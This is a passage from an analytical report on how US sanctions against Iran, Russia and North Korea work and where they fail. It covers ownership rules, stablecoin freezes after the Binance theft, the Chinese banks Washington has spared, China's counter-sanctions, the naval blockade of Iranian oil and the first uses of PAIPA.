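The November round also included the Iran Center for Exchange of Currency and Gold. The Center is insulated because it is based in Iran, works for Iranian traders, and issues bonds that Iran's central bank uses to support trade in roubles and yuan. It was never hard to detect, but listing it mostly warns foreigners who might deal with it, whereas Recaz Star could lose its bank accounts as a result of being listed.

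Secrecy also creates risks for Iran. A client whose money is in a Hong Kong shell company's account cannot easily sue to get it back. The US Treasury claims that middlemen are increasingly failing to send export earnings back to Iran and are stealing some of the money. The Treasury has an interest in spreading distrust within these networks, but theft is a plausible risk when someone else legally owns the account.

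### Rules that cover companies nobody has named

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule removes some of the delay because it blocks any company that blocked persons own at least 50% of, without OFAC having to find and name it. Their stakes are added together, so a trading company is blocked if one blocked person owns 30% and another owns 25%. Indirect stakes count too, so the subsidiaries of a blocked person's holding company can also be blocked. The rule does not cover a company in which blocked persons own only 49%, or one that a blocked person runs but does not own.

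When OFAC designated Opal Exchange's owner, Pedram Pirouzan, on 1 May 2026, the block on paper immediately covered any company in which Pirouzan held at least half the shares. But Pirouzan had registered front companies as a citizen of Dominica, so a bank would have to recognise that the person in the company register was the one on the sanctions list. If a network uses an unlisted owner instead, the ownership rule doesn't appear to apply from the documents. Meritron was once a subsidiary of a company that OFAC designated in July 2025. It is unclear when that tie ended, but a sale before the designation would have kept Meritron outside the automatic block.

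American banks have a strong reason to investigate ownership, because OFAC can fine them for violations they did not know about. Under OFAC's secondary sanctions, a foreign bank risks losing its correspondent accounts if it "knowingly" handles a significant transaction for a designated person. This partly protects careless foreign banks and perhaps gives them a reason not to look too closely. But FinCEN can also move to cut off a bank it finds to be "of primary money laundering concern", as it did with Banque Misr's branches in the Emirates.

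The Commerce Department tried something similar for goods. Its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the Entity List's licence requirements to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Previously, exporters did not need a licence to supply a separately incorporated subsidiary merely because its parent was on the list. The rule would have made exporters do more of the work of finding out who owned their customers.

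The department suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after about six weeks. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing. On 9 November, China likewise extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on certain American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

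For now, a Chinese company on the Entity List can buy some controlled American goods through an unlisted subsidiary, unless another export rule prohibits it. The company does not have to hide that it owns the subsidiary.

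## Does cryptocurrency put payments beyond reach?

A shell company needs a bank account, and a warning to its bank can be enough to get the account closed. Cryptocurrency lets a buyer pay a seller without either having a bank account. The payment moves tokens from one address to another and is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can create an address without giving a name.

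The difficulty of stopping a cryptocurrency payment depends on the token. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. USDT and USDC are stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, in this case the dollar. Their issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze them. The stablecoin A7A5 tracks the rouble, and the Russian company behind it is under US sanctions.

| Token | Who can block a payment | Where holders exchange it for ordinary money |
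|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, ether | Usually nobody, until the coins reach an exchange that holds them for customers | Exchanges and private brokers |
| USDT, USDC | The issuer, at any address | Exchanges and private brokers in most of the world |
| A7A5 | The issuer, which is on the sanctioned side | Exchanges willing to handle it, often after a swap into another token |

An exchange is a business where customers trade tokens for each other or for ordinary money. Large exchanges hold their customers' tokens and need banks to pay out cash, so they can freeze deposits, and the US government can threaten them much as it threatens banks.

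### Coins with no issuer

OFAC has included cryptocurrency addresses in its sanctions entries since 2018, but listing a bitcoin address does not stop coins from leaving it. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (Zola, Medina and Orduna, 2024) tested whether the listings still had an effect, using the 43 people and companies on the SDN List that had bitcoin addresses in February 2024. Thirteen were in China and ten in Russia, and OFAC had sanctioned more than half of the 43 for hacking or other cyber activity.

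Zola and colleagues downloaded the full record of more than 900 million bitcoin transactions. For each listed address, they compared activity before the sanctions with activity over the next 7 days, the next 30 days and the whole period up to 11 February 2024. The sanctions appeared to work for roughly half of the group, while the rest kept moving money through the addresses OFAC had published.

The true number who carried on may be higher, because someone who abandons a listed address can open another in seconds, and the new one would not be in the data. OFAC had also sanctioned some of the group only a few months before the data ended. But anyone can send coins to a listed address, so the owners may not be responsible for some of the activity.

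Zola and colleagues also used labels for some 38 million addresses to trace whom the sanctioned parties dealt with. These parties mostly dealt directly with exchanges and made less use of mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where each came from. Transactions can be stopped at exchanges, so this preference suggests that few of the parties expected to be stopped.

They had some reason for confidence. Binance, the world's largest exchange, pleaded guilty in 2023 to violating US money-laundering laws. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that Binance accounts afterwards took in more than $400 million from Huione Group, a Cambodian firm that the US Treasury has flagged for large-scale laundering. The accounts received another $900 million within a year from a platform that North Korean hackers were using, though other customers may have sent much of it. ICIJ also found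 an account at the exchange HTX belonging to a Russian who specialised in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme.

### Dollar stablecoins

When SCG Plastics took dollars for Iranian resin, the American banks in the chain could stop a payment only while it was passing through them. Tether and Circle can freeze a stablecoin long after the payment by blacklisting the address that holds it, if they have identified that address, so that the tokens there can't be moved. The two companies can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim of a theft, as White explains in *It's always North Korea* (2026).

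Circle is an American company and has to obey primary sanctions. Tether is foreign but keeps much of its reserves in US government debt, so it has a lot to lose (L in the decision rule) if it defies Washington. A sanctioned trader who switches from bank dollars to USDT therefore avoids the correspondent bank but then depends on another company with a lot to lose in the United States.

Freezing does not always work. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected the freezes of USDT and USDC from November 2017 to August 2025 on Ethereum, the blockchain where both tokens have their largest supply. They excluded freezes that the issuers later reversed and those meant to recover tokens sent to the wrong place. They compared the time of each freeze with the record of transfers from the frozen address.

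The issuers had frozen more than $1.5 billion in all, but some addresses were already empty by the time the freeze took effect. A freeze is a transaction that the network has to process, so an issuer with full authority to block an address can still be too late. The owner of an empty address may have seen the freeze coming, or may simply have spent the money. Wu and colleagues also could not observe when an issuer had decided to act, so they could not tell how much of the delay came from the issuer and how much from the network.

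The U.S. Treasury said in a 2026 announcement, *Economic Fury Targets Illicit Oil Revenue Fueling Iran’s Military*, that the campaign against Iran had led to the freezing of nearly half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency linked to the Iranian government. It did not name the tokens or say who froze them. Most were probably stablecoins or coins held at cooperative exchanges, because bitcoin in its owner's wallet is very hard to freeze.

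The frozen sum equals a little over 1% of the value of Iran's crude exports in 2024, but is a poor measure of how much cryptocurrency Iran uses. A freeze captures only the balance at an address that day, and most of a trader's money may have passed through long before. The exchange houses that handle Iran's foreign earnings also work with cryptocurrency exchanges. The U.S. Treasury has warned shipping companies against paying Iran in digital assets for passage through the Strait of Hormuz.

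For Iran, a dollar stablecoin is more flexible than yuan at Bank of Kunlun because many more people will accept it, but the yuan is safer because OFAC cannot freeze it.

### Garantex, Grinex and the rouble token

The Russian exchange Garantex depended on Tether in the same way. OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022, but it kept trading for almost three years. In March 2025, American and European police seized its websites and servers, Tether froze the USDT in its wallets, and Garantex suspended its business. US authorities put the frozen funds at more than $26 million, far less than the $96 billion of transactions they attributed to the exchange since 2019, but an exchange whose customers want USDT can do little without it.

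Garantex's customers moved to a new exchange, Grinex. OFAC sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, saying that Garantex employees had created it and that customers had received A7A5 to make up for what they lost in the freeze.

The company A7 launched the token A7A5 in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025 to help Russian businesses make payments abroad despite Western sanctions. Over $100 billion passed through the token in its first year, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal (2026). Neither Tether nor Circle can freeze A7A5, so it lacks the weakness that brought down Garantex.

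The $100 billion is turnover, and the goods Russians bought with the token were probably worth much less. If one trader swaps $1 million of A7A5 for USDT and another swaps it back the next day, the total rises by $2 million without anyone buying any goods.

A factory in Guangdong has little use for a rouble token such as A7A5, so a Russian importer who holds it will usually have to swap it for USDT or another currency before paying the factory. The importer needs an exchange that handles A7A5 and a counterparty who wants roubles. The counterparty may be harder to find, since Russia's sanctioned banks have the same difficulty selling roubles abroad. Any USDT the importer receives can also be frozen, so A7A5 protects the money only until the swap.

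The United States and the European Union sanctioned exchanges that dealt in the A7A5 token. By late July 2026, trading in it had fallen by 96%, 24 Kanal reported. A fall of that size from the first year's total would leave about $4 billion a year. Sanctions may not explain the whole fall, and some of the business may have moved to channels that are harder to observe. Still, the fall is much steeper than any the designations caused at China's small refineries. A token loses much of its value to every user when exchanges stop handling it, whereas a refinery can keep running with one supplier and one willing bank.

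On 1 October 2026, the US Treasury named A7 a "significant transnational criminal organization" and said that the Iranian government had used the network to evade sanctions, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). FinCEN proposed banning certain transfers involving A7's "sub-agents", which Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7 a ‘significant transnational criminal organization’* (2026) describes as foreign shell companies. The ban would bind American financial institutions, so it would achieve little if A7's money never reached them. A7, the network behind the best-known sanctions-proof token, therefore apparently still needs companies with ordinary bank accounts.

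### The Binance theft

North Korea has almost no US business to lose and gets its cryptocurrency by stealing it. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 incidents since 2017, with $7.4 billion of the $12.8 billion taken in 2026. The largest theft before autumn 2026 was about $1.4 billion from the Dubai exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korean hackers also took $620 million from the game Axie Infinity in 2022 and, in 2026, nearly $300 million from KelpDAO and more than $387 million from the exchange Bitget.

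On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it in roughly 20 minutes. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea denies involvement.

Tether and Circle quickly froze about $2.4 billion, according to White, who thought Binance would almost certainly recover it. That is more than the two issuers had frozen on Ethereum in the nearly eight years that Wu and colleagues studied, although the Binance money was spread over ten blockchains. According to White, other crypto services froze about $600 million more. Other estimates of the total are slightly lower, at nearly $2.7 billion from TRM Labs and $2.85 billion in a later Reuters report.

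TRM Labs credits the Arbitrum Security Council, rather than Tether or Circle, with freezing some of that money. The council is a committee with emergency powers over a network built on Ethereum. Services of this kind can sometimes stop a thief from moving coins but may be unable to return them, so some of the money could end up stuck where neither Binance nor North Korea can use it.

The thieves converted most of what they had left into ether. TRM Labs found that, a day after the theft, they still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. Within days they had used about 12,000 addresses and made some 40,000 transactions, apparently with automated software, so an address that an exchange had checked could receive stolen money hours later.

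It is unknown how much of this has become cash. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters report from four weeks after the theft, says the launderers were getting closer to cashing out some of it. By then more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a service that swaps one token for another, though some of the money may have gone through twice. Another $342 million had passed through a "coinjoin", which combines several people's coins in one transaction to hide their origin. If no money is counted twice, the two services had handled about 27% of the $3.45 billion that nobody had frozen. The money was still cryptocurrency when it came out, and the launderers would need something like a private broker to turn it into cash.

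The FBI publicly asked the computer operators who control THORChain to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain says on its website that it does not censor transactions or check who its customers are. The service may have earned up to $1 million in fees from the stolen money, a very small G in the decision rule. But its operators presumably saw little risk of punishment, and OFAC has few ways to influence a service without a head office or a bank account. Chad Barraford, a co-founder, argued that if THORChain closed, criminals would find another exchange. He may be right, but that exchange might be smaller or charge more.

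North Korea may also have been paid already. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks its hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. ZachXBT, an investigator who went undercover in one such operation, says a single Chinese network laundered over $1 billion for North Korea's Lazarus hacking group (Daodu, 2026, *A Chinese Network Laundered More Than $1 Billion for North Korea's Lazarus*).

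Nobody outside these deals knows what the launderers pay. If they paid half the face value for the $3.45 billion, North Korea would receive about $1.7 billion, or between 4% and 5% of its estimated gross domestic product. It would have lost almost three quarters of what it stole to the freezes and the launderers' cut, but the theft would still have been very profitable.

### Could cryptocurrency pay for a country's trade?

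North Korea does not always need to convert its cryptocurrency into cash. White noted that a 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which several governments set up to track sanctions on the country, found that it had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper. If a copper dealer accepts a stablecoin such as USDT and spends it on more copper, the tokens can pass through many hands without any bank's approval before anyone goes to an exchange.

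The supply of dollar stablecoins is, in theory, large enough to handle such payments on a much bigger scale. USDT and USDC were together worth more than $255 billion in February 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. That is about six times the value of Iran's crude exports in 2024, and the same token can be used to pay for many cargoes in a year.

A dealer paid in cryptocurrency still needs local money for wages and taxes, so somebody eventually has to exchange the tokens. A seller who takes USDT from a sanctioned buyer also risks Tether freezing it, and will probably ask for a higher price. Bitcoin avoids that risk, but its price can fall several per cent before a cargo is unloaded.

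Size also becomes a problem when cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money. Iran's crude exports came to about $3.6 billion a month in 2024, slightly more than all the Binance money that escaped the freezes. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters, in the report AsiaOne carried, that laundering the haul could take months or even years. The comparison overstates Iran's difficulty, because investigators were tracing the stolen coins from the start, while an oil buyer could begin with clean ones. Even so, brokers who could convert billions of dollars in cryptocurrency into cash every month would need the support of large banks, and those banks would have US business to lose.

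Using cryptocurrency also risks exposing past payments, because the ledger is public. Once investigators connect an address to Iran, they can look up every payment it has made or received, along with the addresses on the other side. They could learn as much about payments in yuan only if someone leaked Kunlun's records.

A Shandong refinery that can already pay in yuan through a small local bank therefore has little reason to switch to cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency is more useful to people who have no such bank, or who need to turn roubles into something a foreign supplier will accept. It also suits purchases that are small by the standards of the oil trade but can still matter a great deal. US officials said in 2023 that cybercrime funded about half of North Korea's ballistic missile programme.

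## Why are the largest Chinese banks spared, and what stopped Iran's oil instead?

Small local banks can handle a refinery's payments for Iranian oil, but they can hardly finance the refinery. Hengli, whose Dalian plant OFAC designated in April 2026, expected to arrange 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit for itself and its units that year, according to Bloomberg's *China’s unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026). Much of that presumably had to come from China's big state banks. These banks have a lot of dollar business to lose (L in the decision rule), and they were among the first to turn away Russian customers in 2024. Yet Washington has avoided sanctioning them over Iran, probably in part because the damage would spread to American companies.

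### What blocking a large bank would do

Suppose OFAC blocked one of China's four largest banks, and an American retailer owed $500,000 to a Guangdong furniture factory with an account at that bank. The retailer's bank would have to freeze the payment. The factory would not be paid, the retailer could not get its money back without a licence from OFAC, and the next container of furniture would probably stay in China.

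An American soybean exporter would instead have trouble getting paid. American banks could no longer collect on the letter of credit that the blocked bank had issued for the exporter's Chinese buyer. If the soybeans had already shipped, the exporter would have to find another buyer or wait for OFAC to permit the payment.

Either company could ask its Chinese partner to use a different bank. But a very large bank has millions of customers, and many would try to move at the same time. OFAC could reduce the disruption by allowing a few months to wind down existing business, or by restricting the bank's correspondent accounts instead of blocking it. Even then, companies might leave sooner than the rules required, as they did when OFAC sanctioned part of a Chinese shipping group.

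### The COSCO tankers

On 25 September 2019 OFAC sanctioned two units of COSCO, a state-owned shipping group, for helping to move Iranian oil. The units had only about 40 tankers, but the sanctions caused confusion over whether they also covered the parent's fleet of more than 1,000 ships, according to the Reuters report *U.S. to lift Iran-related sanctions on units of Chinese shipper COSCO* in Lincoln Daily News. The 50 Percent Rule did not extend the block to the parent, but charterers rushed to replace COSCO's ships anyway.

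By 14 October the cost of sending a very large tanker from the US Gulf coast to China had reached a record $21 million, S&P Global reported. Such a ship carries about two million barrels, so freight came to around $10.50 a barrel. That is about the discount Iran was giving its Chinese customers in early 2026, but this cost fell on buyers and sellers of American oil. The rate did not drop below $9.5 million before the end of January. Other factors may have contributed, but Anoop Singh of the shipbroker Braemar ACM called the absence of more than 25 of COSCO's largest tankers "key" to the rise.

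The Treasury twice extended the deadline for companies to end their dealings with the units. On 31 January 2020, days before the second extension ran out, it took the tanker company off the list. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Lifts Sanctions on COSCO's VLCCs* (2020) noted that Washington and Beijing had just concluded a "phase one" trade deal. China had complained about the sanctions during the talks, according to Maritime Professional's *US Lifts Sanctions on COSCO's Dalian Unit* (2020).

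The other unit, which managed ships and crews, stayed on the list. Yu wrote in Xinde Marine News that it had already stopped operating and was going into liquidation. Its disappearance had no obvious effect on freight rates, so Washington had little reason to take it off the list.

Elizabeth Rosenberg, a former Treasury sanctions adviser, concluded that sanctions on "systemically significant" foreign companies were unsustainable. In S&P Global's *End of Cosco sanctions shows US reluctance for penalizing key oil market* (2020), she also pointed to Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer that the United States had released from sanctions a year earlier. A senior official denied that lifting the COSCO sanctions was a change of policy. Kevin Book of ClearView Energy Partners thought China had probably agreed to buy less Iranian oil in return for their removal, so the four months of sanctions may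 have had some effect.

A bank would be harder to replace than 40 tankers. A charterer who loses a COSCO ship can hire another at a higher price, but a factory whose bank is blocked loses its credit line and, for a time, its customers' payments. Blocking a large bank would therefore probably do more damage than the COSCO sanctions did, though the COSCO case can't be used to estimate how much more.

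### Economic Fury

After the war with Iran began in February 2026, the United States first relaxed its oil sanctions. In March the Treasury waived sanctions for 30 days on Iranian oil already at sea, hoping that millions of extra barrels would hold down prices. It let the waiver lapse in April, according to VOV World.

The Treasury then began a campaign called Economic Fury, named after the military's Operation Epic Fury. On 15 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revealed that the department had written to two Chinese banks, which he declined to name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026). The Treasury was willing to sanction them if it could prove that Iranian money was flowing through their accounts. A private letter gives a bank the chance to close those accounts before the problem becomes public, and it doesn't commit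 Washington to imposing sanctions.

Later that month the Treasury warned financial institutions about China's independent refineries and told them to consider raising the risk with Chinese banks, according to Semafor's *Treasury directs banks to steer clear of China’s ‘teapot’ refineries*. OFAC also sanctioned Hengli, and in May it sanctioned 12 more people and companies linked to oil sales by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, some of them in Hong Kong and Dubai. President Trump visited China that month and afterwards indicated he might lift the sanctions on Hengli and four other refineries, according to media reports cited in Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

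### Operation Economic Outcast

On 24 August Bessent announced a much more public campaign, Operation Economic Outcast, meant to "sever every economic lifeline" of the Iranian government. OFAC sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships that day. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* also described new powers to sanction anyone working in Iran's digital-asset, technology, gold, aviation or shipping sectors. Every country would get a deadline for shutting down the Iranian business that Washington had identified there.

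The law firm Orrick thought the new powers added little to what OFAC could already do. Its *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) argued that the campaign's effect might depend on whether the administration would act against larger Chinese companies, including banks.

The Chinese targets on the first day were small. They included traders who had bought laboratory equipment and missile parts for Iran, several Hong Kong front companies and a Chinese-owned tanker. Bessent said that no one was above the reach of US sanctions but would not say whether Chinese banks would be next, according to Webindia123's *No one is above the reach of US sanctions* (2026).

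China's leader, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington the following month. In *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge*, Tang and Amiri (2026) quoted Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador to Malaysia, who thought Bessent had carefully avoided specifics that could disrupt the summit. Craig Singleton of FDD thought Beijing was betting on Washington's reluctance to disrupt it. The planned visit helps explain the timing, but Washington had also spared the largest Chinese banks during its campaign against Russia, when no such visit was near.

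The Treasury aimed its next rounds elsewhere. In August and September it moved against Banque Misr's branches in the Emirates, Golden Global in Istanbul and VTB in Moscow. In November it listed exchange houses and companies that handled payments for Iran's tanker fleet (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Targets Financial Networks Behind Iran’s Tanker Fleet and Oil Trade*). Trump was in Shenzhen that month for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and the trade truce had just been extended into January. The largest Chinese banks appear to have remained untouched into early December.

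### What Beijing can do in return

China warned in late August that it would retaliate if a significant expansion of the sanctions included Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington’s Iran sanctions* (2026). It had created the legal basis for retaliation years earlier and had begun using it that spring.

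China's commerce ministry issued rules in January 2021 that let it forbid anyone in China to comply with foreign sanctions that unfairly restrict Chinese trade with third countries. It first used them on 2 May 2026, in an order protecting Hengli and the four other refineries. The order also binds foreigners living in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). An American bank's subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore be fined in China for refusing Hengli's business and penalized in the United States for accepting it.

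The order was milder in practice than on paper. Companies can apply for an exemption if obeying would cause them exceptional hardship, and the financial regulator had already discouraged the largest banks from making new loans to the refineries. Analysts at Eurasia Group, a consultancy, expected a stronger response if Washington sanctioned the refineries' banks.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, lets a Chinese company sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against it. Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, has relied on the law's principles in two lawsuits over an oil purchase. In July 2023, Haiyue sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong company through two American banks, which never completed the transfers. In February 2024, OFAC designated the Hong Kong company as a front for the Revolutionary Guard, and the banks later told Haiyue that the money was frozen or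 had gone to OFAC. Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in early 2026 for the full sum plus interest. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending when Morrison Foerster described them.

If Haiyue wins, an American bank could lose money in China for obeying a US order. The amount is small for a large bank, but many more Chinese companies could bring the same claim if OFAC blocked a bank with millions of customers.

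China added two more regulations in April 2026. The first creates a "Malicious Entity List" for foreigners who promote sanctions that Beijing considers improper, and authorises surprise inspections. Officials first used this regulation in May to stop Chinese banks and companies from helping a European Union investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The second regulation restricts collecting information about Chinese supply chains, which could make Iranian oil harder to trace and so lower the chance of punishment (p in the rule).

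Beijing can also hurt American industry by restricting exports of rare earths. It does not seem to have carried out its August threat, and in November it extended its suspension of measures against some American companies. Drezner's argument about sanctions applies here too, because if a threat deters Washington from sanctioning Chinese banks, it has succeeded without China having to carry it out.

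### How the oil stopped

Iran exported nearly 650 million barrels of crude in the year to April 2026, about 1.8 million a day, according to Bloomberg's *Iran’s Main Oil Terminals Remain Empty as US Blockade Bites* (2026). Most of it went to China. The US Navy began blockading Iranian ports in mid-April. On 12 May the ship-tracking firm TankerTrackers reported that, as far as it knew, no Iranian crude had got out by sea for 28 days, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Moves to Further Increase Economic Pressure on Iranian Oil Trade* (2026).

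A ceasefire deal then lifted the blockade, and the oil began to move again. The deal broke down, and the navy resumed the blockade in mid-July. United Against Nuclear Iran, a group that campaigns for pressure on Tehran, told Bloomberg that no loaded tanker had escaped since.

| Period | Iranian oil exports | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | nearly 2.7 million barrels a day | US about to reimpose sanctions | S&P Global |
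| December 2019 | under 394,000 barrels a day | Sanctions, no blockade | S&P Global |
| Year to April 2026 | about 1.8 million barrels a day | Sanctions, no blockade until mid-April | Bloomberg |
| Mid-April to 12 May 2026 | no known shipments | Sanctions and blockade | The Maritime Executive |
| July 2026 | almost 1 million barrels a day | Blockade lifted until mid-month | Bloomberg |
| Late August to mid-October 2026 | none | Sanctions and blockade | Bloomberg |

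The figures for 2018 and 2019 include condensate. Most of July's cargoes were loaded in the first half of the month, so Iran was probably exporting well over a million barrels a day while its ports were open.

Tankers can switch off their tracking signals, so Bloomberg also checked European satellite images of Kharg Island, which handles almost all of Iran's crude exports. The images showed no tanker at the crude terminals after late August. A very large tanker needs one or two days to load, and the longest gap between images was three days, so a single ship could have loaded unseen, but a regular trade could hardly have gone unseen for weeks. The only apparent exception, on 10 October, was a small products tanker that shuttled between Iranian ports.

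On 20 November the Treasury announced that there was "no oil on the water" outside the blockade and that Iran had loaded none since Operation Economic Outcast began, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Iranian "Oil Trustees" Accused of Pocketing Regime Oil Revenue* (2026). Kpler, an independent cargo tracker, also found that Iran's oil outside the blockade zone had run out in October, after a last delivery to China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian attacks in Hormuz, Persian Gulf, Gulf of Oman highest*.

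### Sanctions or warships?

In December the Treasury credited both the blockade and its sanctions with stopping Iran's oil loadings, and dated the last one to 25 August, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury says Iran has stopped loading oil since August* (2026). Iran more likely stopped because it had run out of empty tankers than because of the sanctions, since Operation Economic Outcast had begun only the day before. Ships had been unable to leave since mid-July, and during the first blockade Iran had pumped crude into tankers to store it.

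The Chinese buyers' behaviour also suggests that it was mainly the navy that stopped Iran's oil. They took Iranian oil until the last cargo outside the blockade arrived in October, more than a month into the new campaign. Exports fell to nothing when the navy closed the ports, recovered when it opened them and fell again when it closed them. In April, Bessent had predicted "a pause in Chinese buying" because of the blockade (Rediff's *If Iranian money flows in your accounts*).

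The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the blockade from that of sanctions. Economic Fury began at about the same time as the first blockade, and the ceasefire may have made buyers less afraid of sanctions as well as opening the ports. Sanctions may also have reduced what Iran earned from oil it had already sold, by giving the "oil trustees" who sell crude for Tehran an excuse to withhold payment when their accounts are under sanctions. In November the Treasury accused the trustees of keeping much of the money, and Iran was trying to recover billions of dollars from them.

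Sanctions once cut Iran's oil exports drastically without a blockade. Exports fell by about 85% between April 2018 and December 2019, although the tracking may have missed some cargoes transferred between ships at sea. By then, China was taking more than half of what remained. Buyers with US business to protect had mostly left, and the later recovery in exports depended on refineries with little US business.

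A blockade can stop oil even when the buyer has nothing to lose from sanctions. A Shandong refinery can ignore OFAC and pay in yuan through a bank with no American account, but its oil still has to pass the US Navy. But a blockade is dangerous and expensive. Reported attacks on ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz exceeded 30 in October, the most since the war began. Chinese refiners turned to other sellers, which pushed up oil prices and helped cause what Bloomberg called a historic rally in freight. In late November, Iran was reportedly preparing a convoy of more than 14 tankers to challenge the blockade (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran prepares oil tanker convoy to break US naval blockade*). The navy was still enforcing the blockade on 4 December, according to UANI's *Iran Shipping Update* (2026).

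### Could tougher sanctions have worked?

Some sanctions experts would say that Washington never really tried. Those interviewed in Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the August campaign could work only if the United States acted on its threats. They could point out that in 2026 Washington waived sanctions on Iranian oil in March, considered lifting them on the refineries in May and left the largest Chinese banks alone in August. Yet those banks are the part of the system most likely to respond to pressure, as they did over Russia.

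But the large banks may have little Iranian business left to give up, because smaller ones handle many of the oil payments. Blocking a large bank would therefore work mainly by pressuring Beijing to order the small banks and refineries to stop. China might give such an order. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought it would cut its imports to help end the war but would not help bring down the Iranian government. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports or fining American banks. Washington had lifted sanctions on COSCO's tankers after four months of high freight rates, so Beijing would have good reason to expect it to give in again.

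In 2026 the United States accepted higher freight rates and oil prices for the sake of a blockade, so its tolerance for such costs can change in wartime. But fully blocking one of the largest Chinese banks would probably have done more economic damage than any administration would accept for long, and both governments knew it. The argument that sanctions were never fully tried is stronger for lighter penalties. The Treasury could have limited a large bank's correspondent accounts without closing them, or blocked a mid-sized bank with some dollar business. Either step would have disrupted much less American trade. Instead, the Treasury wrote to two banks, neither of which has been publicly named.

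## What have sanctions for stealing AI technology done so far?

The blockade of Iran worked because oil has to travel by ship, but stolen technology can leave a country over the internet in minutes, so the United States has to act against the people who take it, buy it or pay for it. One tool is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), a January 2023 law that provides for sanctions on foreigners over the theft of American trade secrets. The United States first used it three years later, in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, and used it again in October against a Chinese AI start-up and its investor.

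### What PAIPA allows

The law, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the President to report to Congress at least once a year and to name foreigners who fall into any of four groups:

1. People and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets.
2. Those that gave significant support to the theft, including money, technology, goods or services.
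3. Companies that anyone in the first two groups owns or controls, and anyone acting on their behalf.
4. The chief executives and directors of the companies in the first two groups.

The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023 and must pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The threat standard leaves the government a lot of discretion, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*. People who should have known also count as acting "knowingly". The provision on supporters does not use that word, so the President can apparently sanction an investor without showing that it knew about the theft.

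A company named in the report faces at least five of twelve penalties. The twelve include blocking its property, putting it on the Entity List, limiting its loans from US banks and barring its officers from the United States. Individuals automatically have their property blocked and face a visa ban. The President can waive the sanctions in the national interest but must notify Congress within 15 days. The law does not allow a ban on importing goods, and it expires in January 2030.

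The five penalties that Washington chose in February were blocking, a ban on US bank loans above $10 million a year, bans on foreign-exchange and banking transactions under US jurisdiction, and a ban on significant American investment. Blocking already forbids almost everything the other four do, and it also forbids smaller loans from American banks. A company with no American money therefore loses about as little from all five penalties as it would from blocking alone. Blocking also forbids Americans to sell the company chips, but the Entity List could go further by restricting foreign companies that resell controlled American chips.

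PAIPA also puts less pressure on foreign banks than the Iran sanctions do. A bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for certain sanctioned Iranians risks losing its US correspondent accounts, whatever the payment is for. PAIPA applies to a bank only if it supported the theft or helped someone profit from it, so a Shanghai bank that only processes a sanctioned start-up's payroll might not be covered. The government can close this gap by using another sanctions programme alongside PAIPA, as it did in the first case.

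### A broker in St Petersburg

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, the cybersecurity unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight components of cyber exploits, tools that use software flaws to break into devices. Trenchant made them only for the US government and a few allies.

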